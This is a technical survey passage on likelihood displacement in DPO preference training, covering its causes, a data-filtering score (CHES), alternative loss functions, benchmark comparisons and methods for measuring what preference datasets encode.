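Overlap is common in preference data. Yang and colleagues found a positive overlap in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, measured with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. A small overlap only slows the chosen response's rise, so not all of these pairs undergo displacement. One of their examples pairs two nearly identical sentences about a character taking a coke from a cooler. In another, both replies are the single word "Female." An exact duplicate has no effect on DPO because its two gradients cancel, so the risk comes from pairs that are close but not identical.

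### Training on "No" over "Never"

Earlier explanations of displacement pointed to limited model capacity, long replies, large numbers of training examples, or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that removes most of these. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in a single token whether it agreed. They trained on one prompt at a time, with one pair of tokens. The chosen token lost probability in every run. These are averages over ten prompts, measured at the point of the largest drop:

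| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no"; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
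| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

A model has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front, so a shift in probability among them makes no difference to a reader. The harmful shifts came from pairs whose two tokens meant almost the same thing. Results were similar for base models without the initial fine-tuning.

A preferred response can become less likely because of how the network scores tokens in its last step. Each token has a stored list of numbers, called its unembedding, and its score depends on how well that list lines up with the network's current hidden state. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. In the invented example below, the first number in each unembedding is roughly how affirmative the token is, and the second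 is how common it is as a one-word answer. The hidden state moves by half the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never", and nothing else changes.

| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 0.10 | 0.47 |

"No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). The subtraction cancels the negative meaning the two words share, so the difference has a larger dot product with "Yes" (2 + 1 = 3) than with "No" (−2 + 1 = −1). The model now ranks "No" further above "Never", as the label required, but the probability of "Yes" has more than quadrupled. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for single tokens, the log-probability of each token outside the pair changes by a shift common to all such tokens plus an amount proportional to the token's alignment with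 this difference.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same team then tried a realistic task, training Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, they sampled two replies from the model and used a judge model to label each one as a refusal or not. If only one reply was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a small reward model determined which reply was preferred.

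DPO reduced the loss but made both Gemma and Llama less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because the training had no helpfulness goal.

The starting models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals. These pairs resemble a preference for "No" over "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant replies, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

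To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a score from their analysis of longer replies. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition, overlap minus the chosen response's own term, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score is an approximation because it sets every coefficient to one, while the exact expression gives each pair of positions its own coefficient. But a developer can compute it before training, in a single pass over the data.

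They tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another general preference dataset. For each model, they picked five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen responses became much less probable in the highest-scoring group and more probable in the lowest-scoring group. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the match between their final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

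Pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. In current models, almost all hidden states have positive inner products with one another, so each extra token in the rejected response raises the score. For the refusal data, the team therefore used a length-corrected version of CHES and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on this subset no longer reduced refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when the team kept more.

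### What win rates predict

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares two win rates for each reply. The true win rate is how often the reply beats those it is paired with in the dataset. The implied win rate is the rate that the current policy's implicit rewards predict for the same comparisons. According to the paper's theorem, a DPO step makes a reply more likely if its true win rate is above the implied one and less likely if it is below. The change is larger when the gap is wider and when the reply appears more often in the data.

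Suppose the correction wins 73.1% of its comparisons with the agreement. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so the implied win rate is 50%. Training then makes the correction more likely until the implied win rate reaches 73.1%.

However, most real datasets contain each reply only once. A reply that appears once, as the chosen response, has an observed win rate of 100%, and the implied rate is always lower. According to the theorem, the reply's probability should therefore rise at every step, whereas in displacement it falls. The theorem fails to predict this because it includes the effect of a reply's own gradient but not the effects of updates to other replies.

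Experiments in the same paper show how much this omission matters. After one step on a single pair, the probability of the chosen response rose, as did that of a reply with a similar meaning, while the rejected response became less probable and unrelated replies barely changed. After one step on a whole set of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less probable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to interference between replies with related meanings, so an update for one prompt can make the chosen response to another less probable. Displacement can happen without interference between pairs, as the single-prompt experiments with "No" and "Never" show, but interference creates many more ways for it to happen in a large dataset.

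The theorem predicts no change for a reply that appears in no pair. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model that handles such replies badly before training will still do so afterwards. But the probability of such a reply can change. The question in the Great Wall example is in no pair, and its probability still ends at 0.36 or 0.84. The result is better read to mean that the data contains no information about whether an absent reply should become more or less likely.

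A companion result generalises the previous section's example of two policies that both minimise the DPO loss. Starting from any such policy, one can divide the probabilities of all the replies in the data by the same factor and spread the freed probability over absent replies in any way, and the result still minimises the loss. In the example, dividing by four turns the correction's doubled probability into the halved one.

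### Why likely replies tend to gain

If the data doesn't determine where the freed probability goes, the model's starting point might. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect". When training lowers one token's probability, each other token's raw score rises in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

The effect is strongest when the rejected token is already rare. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the last. One large step gives 0.96, 0.04 and 0.002. The rejected token could lose at most 0.01, but the middle token, which the step didn't target, lost more than half of its probability to the top one. If the probabilities instead start at 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, the same step gives 0.66, 0.10 and 0.24, so the middle token's probability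 hardly changes.

Lowering the scores of a rejected reply's tokens also lowers the scores of other replies, which can include the preferred one, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. At the position where the two replies first differ, training also raises the chosen token's score, which cancels this effect. After that point the replies have different contexts, and training only lowers the scores of the rejected reply's tokens, so the decrease spreads to other replies.

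Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on six Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses along with paraphrases, answers to other questions and random sentences. All of these became less probable during DPO. They also recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, and the total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Together, these tokens are not necessarily a reply the model would write, so the increase shows only that its predictions became more concentrated.

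This helps explain why DPO often works better on replies sampled from the model itself. Replies by people or other models are often improbable under the policy, and lowering their probability further causes the most squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that process images, where rejected responses that were already easy to tell from the chosen ones caused the problem. Other methods carry the same risk because they also push probabilities down. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists machine unlearning and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, among them.

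Jian and colleagues conclude more broadly that starting probabilities determine the size of the changes, while the gradient overlap determines their direction. The part about size is mostly arithmetic, since a response that starts at a probability of 0.001 can't lose much. Their more substantial claim is that when the chosen response becomes less likely, the probability it loses goes mainly to the response that was most likely before training.

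In one experiment, researchers sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from a small Qwen model. They then trained it on five correct answers against five incorrect ones, leaving the model's most likely answer out of both groups. The five correct answers became more likely and the five incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted answer also became more likely. Because the chosen answers gained probability too, the result illustrates probability leaking to a response outside the training pairs, not displacement.

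A high starting probability helps a reply gain probability, but the geometry of the embeddings can outweigh this effect. In the single-token experiment with Llama-3-8B, the probability of the chosen "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The refusal experiment also used replies sampled from the model, so their starting probabilities were probably not especially low.

### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the replies that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the Great Wall example, the question is a reasonable reply, so halving the correction's probability does little damage. If the third reply had instead been the line plus an invented quotation from an astronaut, the probabilities and the loss would be the same, but the policy would be much worse.

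A chosen response is also only one wording of an answer, so it can become less likely because the model has spread its probability over equally good wordings, as in the shift from "Yes" to "yes". DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks even though the chosen responses became less likely, which suggests that the fall is often harmless. But in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the paraphrases of the chosen response that they tracked fell in probability faster than the response itself, so a fall can't be assumed to be harmless.

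Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether models that give chosen responses a higher probability produce better output. (This is a different Shi from the one who compared RLHF with DPO.) They trained Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, and used a reward model to compare the outputs with those of other chatbots. Higher probabilities didn't reliably improve the output and sometimes made it worse. Very large margins also made it worse, especially for DPO after about 1,000 steps. Models with higher chosen probabilities recalled facts better, while slightly lower probabilities made the output more varied and helped on new prompts. A reward model judged all of this, so people might have preferred different outputs.

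Two proposed signs that the probability of preferred responses has fallen too far use the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a drop in how evenly probability is spread among those ten. As the preferred responses become less likely, the spread should first become more even, because their tokens still lead, but by a shrinking margin. If it then becomes less even, other tokens have taken the lead. The second sign is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random and can lead a model to switch languages in the middle of a reply.

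### A defect of the loss or of the data

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can reduce the loss just by making the rejected response less likely, even if the chosen one becomes no more likely. In the Great Wall example, halving the probability of the rejected agreement from 0.20 to 0.10 adds as much to the margin as doubling the probability of the chosen correction from 0.30 to 0.60. Halving the agreement's probability again, to 0.05, adds the same amount with a change half as large.

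A stronger version holds that displacement is inevitable. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes this argument to later work by Rafailov and colleagues, and it rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

The policy's average log-probability on replies sampled from the reference model falls whenever the policy moves away from that model. If the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, their log-probability falls too. Developers often make them typical by fine-tuning on them before DPO, and Ren and Sutherland found that more of this fine-tuning led to larger falls. But a chosen response that isn't typical can become more likely while the average falls. In the policy where the correction's probability doubles, the average change in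 log-probability over all three replies is −0.28.

The data may be to blame, since the same loss can work well on other pairs. When Razin and colleagues ran unmodified DPO on human-labelled SORRY-Bench replies from a varied set of models, the chosen responses became more probable. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still linked displacement to pairs whose two replies are similar under model-dependent measures.

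Changing the loss instead of the data can also keep preferred responses from becoming less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Under DPO, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of the rejected responses by 26.4, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.9. With a loss that weakens the downward push on rejected responses once they are unlikely, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose by about 1.2 on the same data.

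Ren and Sutherland tried to prevent squeezing without changing the loss. They first fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and rejected responses so that the rejected ones would be less rare. In their tests, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's replies to the baseline's in 65% to 69% of comparisons after two to six passes of DPO. When Mouiche and Bahi used the same preparation, the chosen responses still became less likely, dropping by 12.2 units. These results are compatible because a model's replies can improve without the exact chosen text becoming more probable.

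The loss makes displacement possible because it gives both Great Wall outcomes the same value. The evidence suggests that whether displacement happens depends on both the pairs and the model's representations. CHES is calculated from a particular model's hidden states, and the same pair can be risky for one model and safe for another, so "defect of the data" is a misleading description.

A label that prefers one refusal to another is also valid, and may record a real difference in tone or clarity. But because both replies refuse, neither DPO nor a reward model could learn the value of refusing from that pair. An extra loss term that kept the chosen responses probable stopped the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised the refusal rate more. Most of the pairs left after filtering compared a refusal with a compliant reply.

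## Losses that set a different target for the same pair

DPO can give the same loss to a policy that doubles the correction's probability and one that halves it. One remedy is to replace the loss, and most proposed replacements keep the same preference pairs but set a different target for them.

Write $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, whose difference is the margin $m$. The two Great Wall outcomes then look like this:

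| | $\rho_w$ | $\rho_l$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction doubles (0.30 → 0.60) | 0.693 | −1.609 | 2.303 |
| Correction halves (0.30 → 0.15) | −0.693 | −2.996 | 2.303 |

A loss that depends only on the margin has to give both outcomes the same value, whatever its shape.

### A fixed target for the margin

If every label on a pair agrees, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic curve with a squared distance from a target:

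$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5. Training raises a smaller margin, stops at 5, and pulls a larger one back down.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) summarises a more general objective that explains why IPO sets a different target from DPO. The policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty, where p is the probability that people prefer its reply to an alternative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). This is 4.6 when p is 99% and infinite when p is 100%, so a reply that everyone prefers outweighs any finite KL penalty. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, so raising p from 99% to 100% adds only 0.01.

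Suppose 73.1% of labels favour the correction over the agreement, and β = 1. DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, and IPO's at 0.23. If the labels are unanimous, the margin that minimises IPO's loss rises to 0.5.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) places both losses in a wider family of functions of βm that also includes SLiC, whose loss, max(0, 1 − βm), is zero once βm reaches 1. Distilled DPO, a baseline in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), has a squared loss like IPO's, but its target grows with the gap between the two replies' ratings.

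None of these losses distinguishes between the two Great Wall outcomes. At β = 1, the IPO loss is 3.25 for both. A finite target can limit displacement, because widening the margin past the target does not lower the loss, but a policy can still reach the target while the correction becomes less likely.

### Average probability per token

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|:

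$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant γ is a target for the gap between the two scores. Unlike with IPO's target, the loss continues to fall as the gap grows past γ.

SimPO has no reference model, so it scores a reply by its average log-probability per token under the current model. DPO correctly ranks the earlier pair, whose log-probabilities are −135 (chosen) and −126 (rejected). If both replies are 100 tokens long, their SimPO scores before multiplying by β are −1.35 and −1.26, so SimPO ranks the rejected reply higher.

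For replies of equal length, SimPO gives the two Great Wall outcomes the same loss, because the correction is 15 times as probable as the agreement in both. With unequal lengths the losses differ, but which outcome gets the lower loss depends only on which reply is longer. Both log-probabilities are log 4 lower when the correction's probability is halved than when it is doubled. SimPO divides each log-probability by the reply's length, which shrinks this drop more for the longer reply. SimPO therefore gives the lower loss to the policy that halved the correction's probability if the correction is the longer reply, and to the policy that doubled it if the correction is shorter.

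### Ties as a third outcome

DPO has no way to represent a judgment that two replies are equally good, so developers often throw such pairs away. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that include ties. In the Rao–Kupper version, with $d = \beta m$,

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

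The number α is the smallest difference a judge can notice. Chen and colleagues set $e^\alpha = 3$, so that two equally good replies tie half the time. The loss is the negative log probability of the outcome the judge recorded. A win label raises the margin, and a tie label moves it towards zero.

The tests of the tie-aware losses used translation and summarisation, not dialogue. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO made the model's translations worse. Models trained on the same mixture with the tie-aware losses did about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and had a smaller KL divergence from the reference model.

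The team also checked whether each trained model's margins could separate clear pairs from ties on new sentences. With β = 0.1 and the Rao–Kupper rule, the accuracies were:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao–Kupper loss on clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

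Performance on ties improved, but performance on clear pairs fell by 12.6 points. Ordinary DPO had mostly treated ties as near-certain wins for one response.

A tie label could make pairs of near-identical replies less risky, since it removes the pressure to separate them. It doesn't keep both replies from becoming less probable, though, because the margin is still zero if both probabilities fall by a factor of ten.

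### Scoring each reply on its own

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. Each training example is a single response with a mark of good or bad. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives its outline as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \in \text{good}}\big[w(y)\,\ell_+(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \in \text{bad}}\big[w(y)\,\ell_-(y)\big]$$

The term $\ell_+$ falls as a good reply becomes more probable relative to the reference model, and $\ell_-$ falls as a bad reply becomes less probable. The weights $w$ can make good and bad marks count differently. This follows prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

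A loss of this kind can distinguish the Great Wall outcomes because each reply enters separately. A related loss, APO-Zero, works on pairs but is a sum of one term for each reply, $-\sigma(\beta\rho_w) + \sigma(\beta\rho_l)$. At β = 1, the loss is −0.50 when the correction's probability doubles and −0.29 when it halves, and lower is better.

A more direct approach keeps DPO's comparison and adds a term for the chosen response's own probability:

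$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The extra term is −log 0.60 = 0.51 for the doubled correction and −log 0.15 = 1.90 for the halved one. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.61 and 1.99. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), one of the baselines in *SimPER* (2025), combines a likelihood term with a comparison that uses no reference model. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also has one, but it compares the replies' odds, π/(1 − π), and puts λ on the comparison instead:

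$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The likelihood term can reduce performance. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and then applied ORPO with and without the term. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, the win rate was 24.1% without the term and 13.4% with it. DPO scored 23.4%.

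This put a heavy weight on likelihood training. The team tried values of λ only up to 1, and 1 worked best for the single-stage versions of the method, so a lighter likelihood term might have done less harm. The model had also just been fine-tuned on the same dataset, so it probably had little left to learn from the term. By contrast, such a term prevented real damage in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues.

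### A weaker push on the rejected response

DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_w - f\beta\rho_l\big)$$

In the previous section's gradient example, a DPO step changed the chosen response's log-probability by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected one's by 2 − 5 = −3, so the margin grew by 2. With f = 0.8, leaving aside the pair's overall weight, the chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one's by 2 − 4 = −2, so the margin grows by 1.4. With f = 0.5, the chosen response's log-probability doesn't fall, but the margin grows by only 0.5. When the two gradients overlap, a smaller f keeps the chosen response's log-probability higher but usually increases the margin less.

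At β = 1 and f = 0.5, the loss is 0.20 for the doubled correction and 0.37 for the halved one. At f = 0.9, the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.11 and 0.13.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback. With f = 0.95, Llama's perplexity on chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability the model gives each token, so lower perplexity means the responses are more probable under the model. As f fell, the implicit reward ranked fewer test pairs correctly. Setting f above 1 is dangerous when gradients overlap, and at f = 1.05 Llama soon produced unreadable text.

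Whether the replies improved is less clear. The team tried 16 settings of f, some constant and some changing during training, and scored each on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4o marks out of 10:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| Best of 16 settings | 6.74 | 7.04 |

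Seven settings beat DPO on Llama and three on Qwen. Picking the best of 16 scores on 80 questions will usually produce some improvement by chance. In a separate test, a judge model preferred DPO-Shift's replies when f was close to 1, but its instructions were to reward closeness to a reference answer from the dataset, which favors a method designed to keep chosen responses probable.

### Changing the divergence

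The KL penalty is one member of a family called f-divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions as $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, f\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$. KL has $f(t) = t\log t$. With another suitable function, the derivation of DPO still goes through and gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{f} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big), \qquad t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

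In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) work out which functions $f$ are suitable. In the simple case, the slope $f'(t)$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. The function doesn't have to be convex, although earlier work had assumed it did.

To counter displacement, Pipano and colleagues add a second condition, that f has its minimum at 1 or above. The DPO loss also corresponds to a weaker version of the RLHF problem, in which the penalty covers only the replies in the dataset. Suppose f has its minimum at some t = c no greater than 1, and some reply outside the data has a reward at least as high as every reply in it. Then any solution to the weaker problem gives each reply in the data at most c times its reference probability. For KL, c is 1/e, or about 0.37. If the question had a higher reward than the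 correction, the correction's probability could end no higher than 0.30 × 0.37 = 0.11. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary to avoid displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

SquaredPO uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$. Its slope is $(\log t)/t$, so the loss looks like DPO's with a β that grows as a reply becomes less probable.

On the Great Wall outcomes, SquaredPO unexpectedly gives the lower loss to the policy that halved the correction's probability, because the agreement's fall to a twentieth of its starting probability outweighs everything else. At β = 1, the gap inside the logistic function is 8.4 when the correction's probability doubles and 58.5 when it halves.

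In practice it still reduced displacement. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries for four passes with β = 0.01. Chosen responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO. Of those that fell during DPO's first pass, 99.6% kept falling in every later pass, against 4.2% for SquaredPO. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the original model:

| Passes | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
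|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but barely improved on the model it started from. The team used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so it might do better with different settings.

They attribute the stability to the rising β, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model when a chosen response becomes less probable. Judging by the formula, SquaredPO also appears to stop training on a pair much sooner than DPO. Suppose the rejected response has become 1,000 times less probable and the chosen one hasn't changed. At β = 0.01, the gap is 0.07 for DPO, which still gives the pair a weight of 0.48. For SquaredPO the gap is 69, and the pair has almost no further influence.

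### Comparisons with equal tuning

New losses usually look better than DPO in the papers that introduce them. *ConfPO* (2025) describes SimPO as a clear improvement over DPO on standard benchmarks but notes that many other variants show no consistent advantage.

Gorbatovski and colleagues gave eight losses the same treatment, searching at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They separated ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, from their likelihood terms and used those terms only in an earlier fine-tuning stage. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with an uncertainty of roughly two points either way:

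| Compares the two replies | Win rate | Scores each reply separately | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

All four losses in the left half beat all four in the right half, and the same split appeared with Mistral 7B. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the differences were small and inconsistent. On a simple summarisation task, models trained with almost every loss won more than 90% of comparisons.

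APO-Zero, Cal-DPO, NCA and ASFT all respond to the chosen response's own probability, so they can favour the doubled correction over the halved one, yet they produced worse chat models. This counts against attempts to fix displacement through the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such losses keep pushing both scores on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which leaves less capacity for harder pairs. However, the benchmarks measure general helpfulness, so they might not reveal the loss of refusals that displacement can cause.

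*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 other losses on school mathematics problems, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each. DPO averaged 49.8% correct. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference from DPO was that SimPO did worse, at 38.2%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

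Li used fixed settings instead of tuning them for each loss, which may have hurt SimPO. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a pair reaches SimPO's target only when the chosen response's tokens are typically about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. Almost every pair therefore keeps a weight near 0.62 throughout training, whereas DPO gives less weight to pairs the model has already learned. This can't explain why SimPO did best on the larger model, a result Li attributes to scale.

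### The loss or the pairs

With equal tuning, switching between losses that compare the two replies changes little. Li estimates the effect of the loss at about one percentage point, compared with about nine for training on newly generated answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. The nine-point comparison also changes the training signal, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Neither Li nor Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the preference pairs.

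Studies that do vary the pairs find clear effects, mostly with DPO alone. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that better chosen responses consistently improved the model, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They support this with a formula for the policy that minimises DPO's loss when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

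$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel. The best policy then reproduces the chosen responses, so its quality can't exceed theirs.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), by contrast, compared 21 ways of building pairs from a model's own samples and found it critical to take the rejected response from about two standard deviations below the average reward. The results may be compatible because, in the formula, changing the rejected responses matters little where chosen responses are rare but can matter a great deal where the chosen and rejected distributions overlap, as they often do when both responses come from the same model.

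*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) comes closest to a joint test, applying the same selection method with both DPO and SLiC. With either loss, training on the selected 50% to 65% of pairs generally beat training on all of them. The most useful pairs differed between models, so a subset that improves one model can make another worse.

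## Measuring which properties a preference dataset encodes

If the pairs matter more than the loss, a developer needs to know what the pairs contain. A public dataset can hold tens of thousands of pairs, each with two long replies and a label that shows which reply was preferred but not why. Reading a few dozen pairs isn't enough to tell how often annotators chose the more accurate reply, or the one with more bullet points.

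### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a property that differs between the two replies in enough pairs for the dataset to reveal a preference about it, which depends only on the prompts and replies. An expressed preference is a property that predicts which reply the annotator chose, so it also depends on the labels.

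Honesty can fail to predict the labels in a preference dataset because the paired replies don't differ in honesty or because the annotators are indifferent to it. If both replies in each of 1,000 pairs correct the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space, the labels can't show how much the annotators value honesty. If 400 pairs in another dataset compare an honest reply with a dishonest one, and the annotators pick the honest one 200 times, the labels suggest that they were indifferent.

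Training on preference pairs can change a property that the pairs don't measure. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO on pairs of refusals made models refuse less often.

The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on where its replies came from. Annotators for PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled its replies from 21 different models with high randomness. Movva and colleagues found that these replies differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. Community Alignment used a single model to write four replies with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they give practical steps or advice about mindset. A developer can run this kind of check on the replies before paying for any labels.

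### Testing properties named in advance

The simplest way to find expressed preferences is to list candidate properties, measure each one in both replies, and see whether the differences predict the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one reply contained a list, annotators chose that reply 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose that reply 54.4% of the time.

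Surface properties of a response are often as informative about people's ratings as the qualities people say they care about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) found that length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with people's ratings as text-based measures of the qualities a survey had asked them about.

We can't tell from a count whether annotators liked the list itself or something that came with it, such as accuracy. Adding accuracy to the regression would help separate the two, but only if someone had thought to measure it and could do so well.

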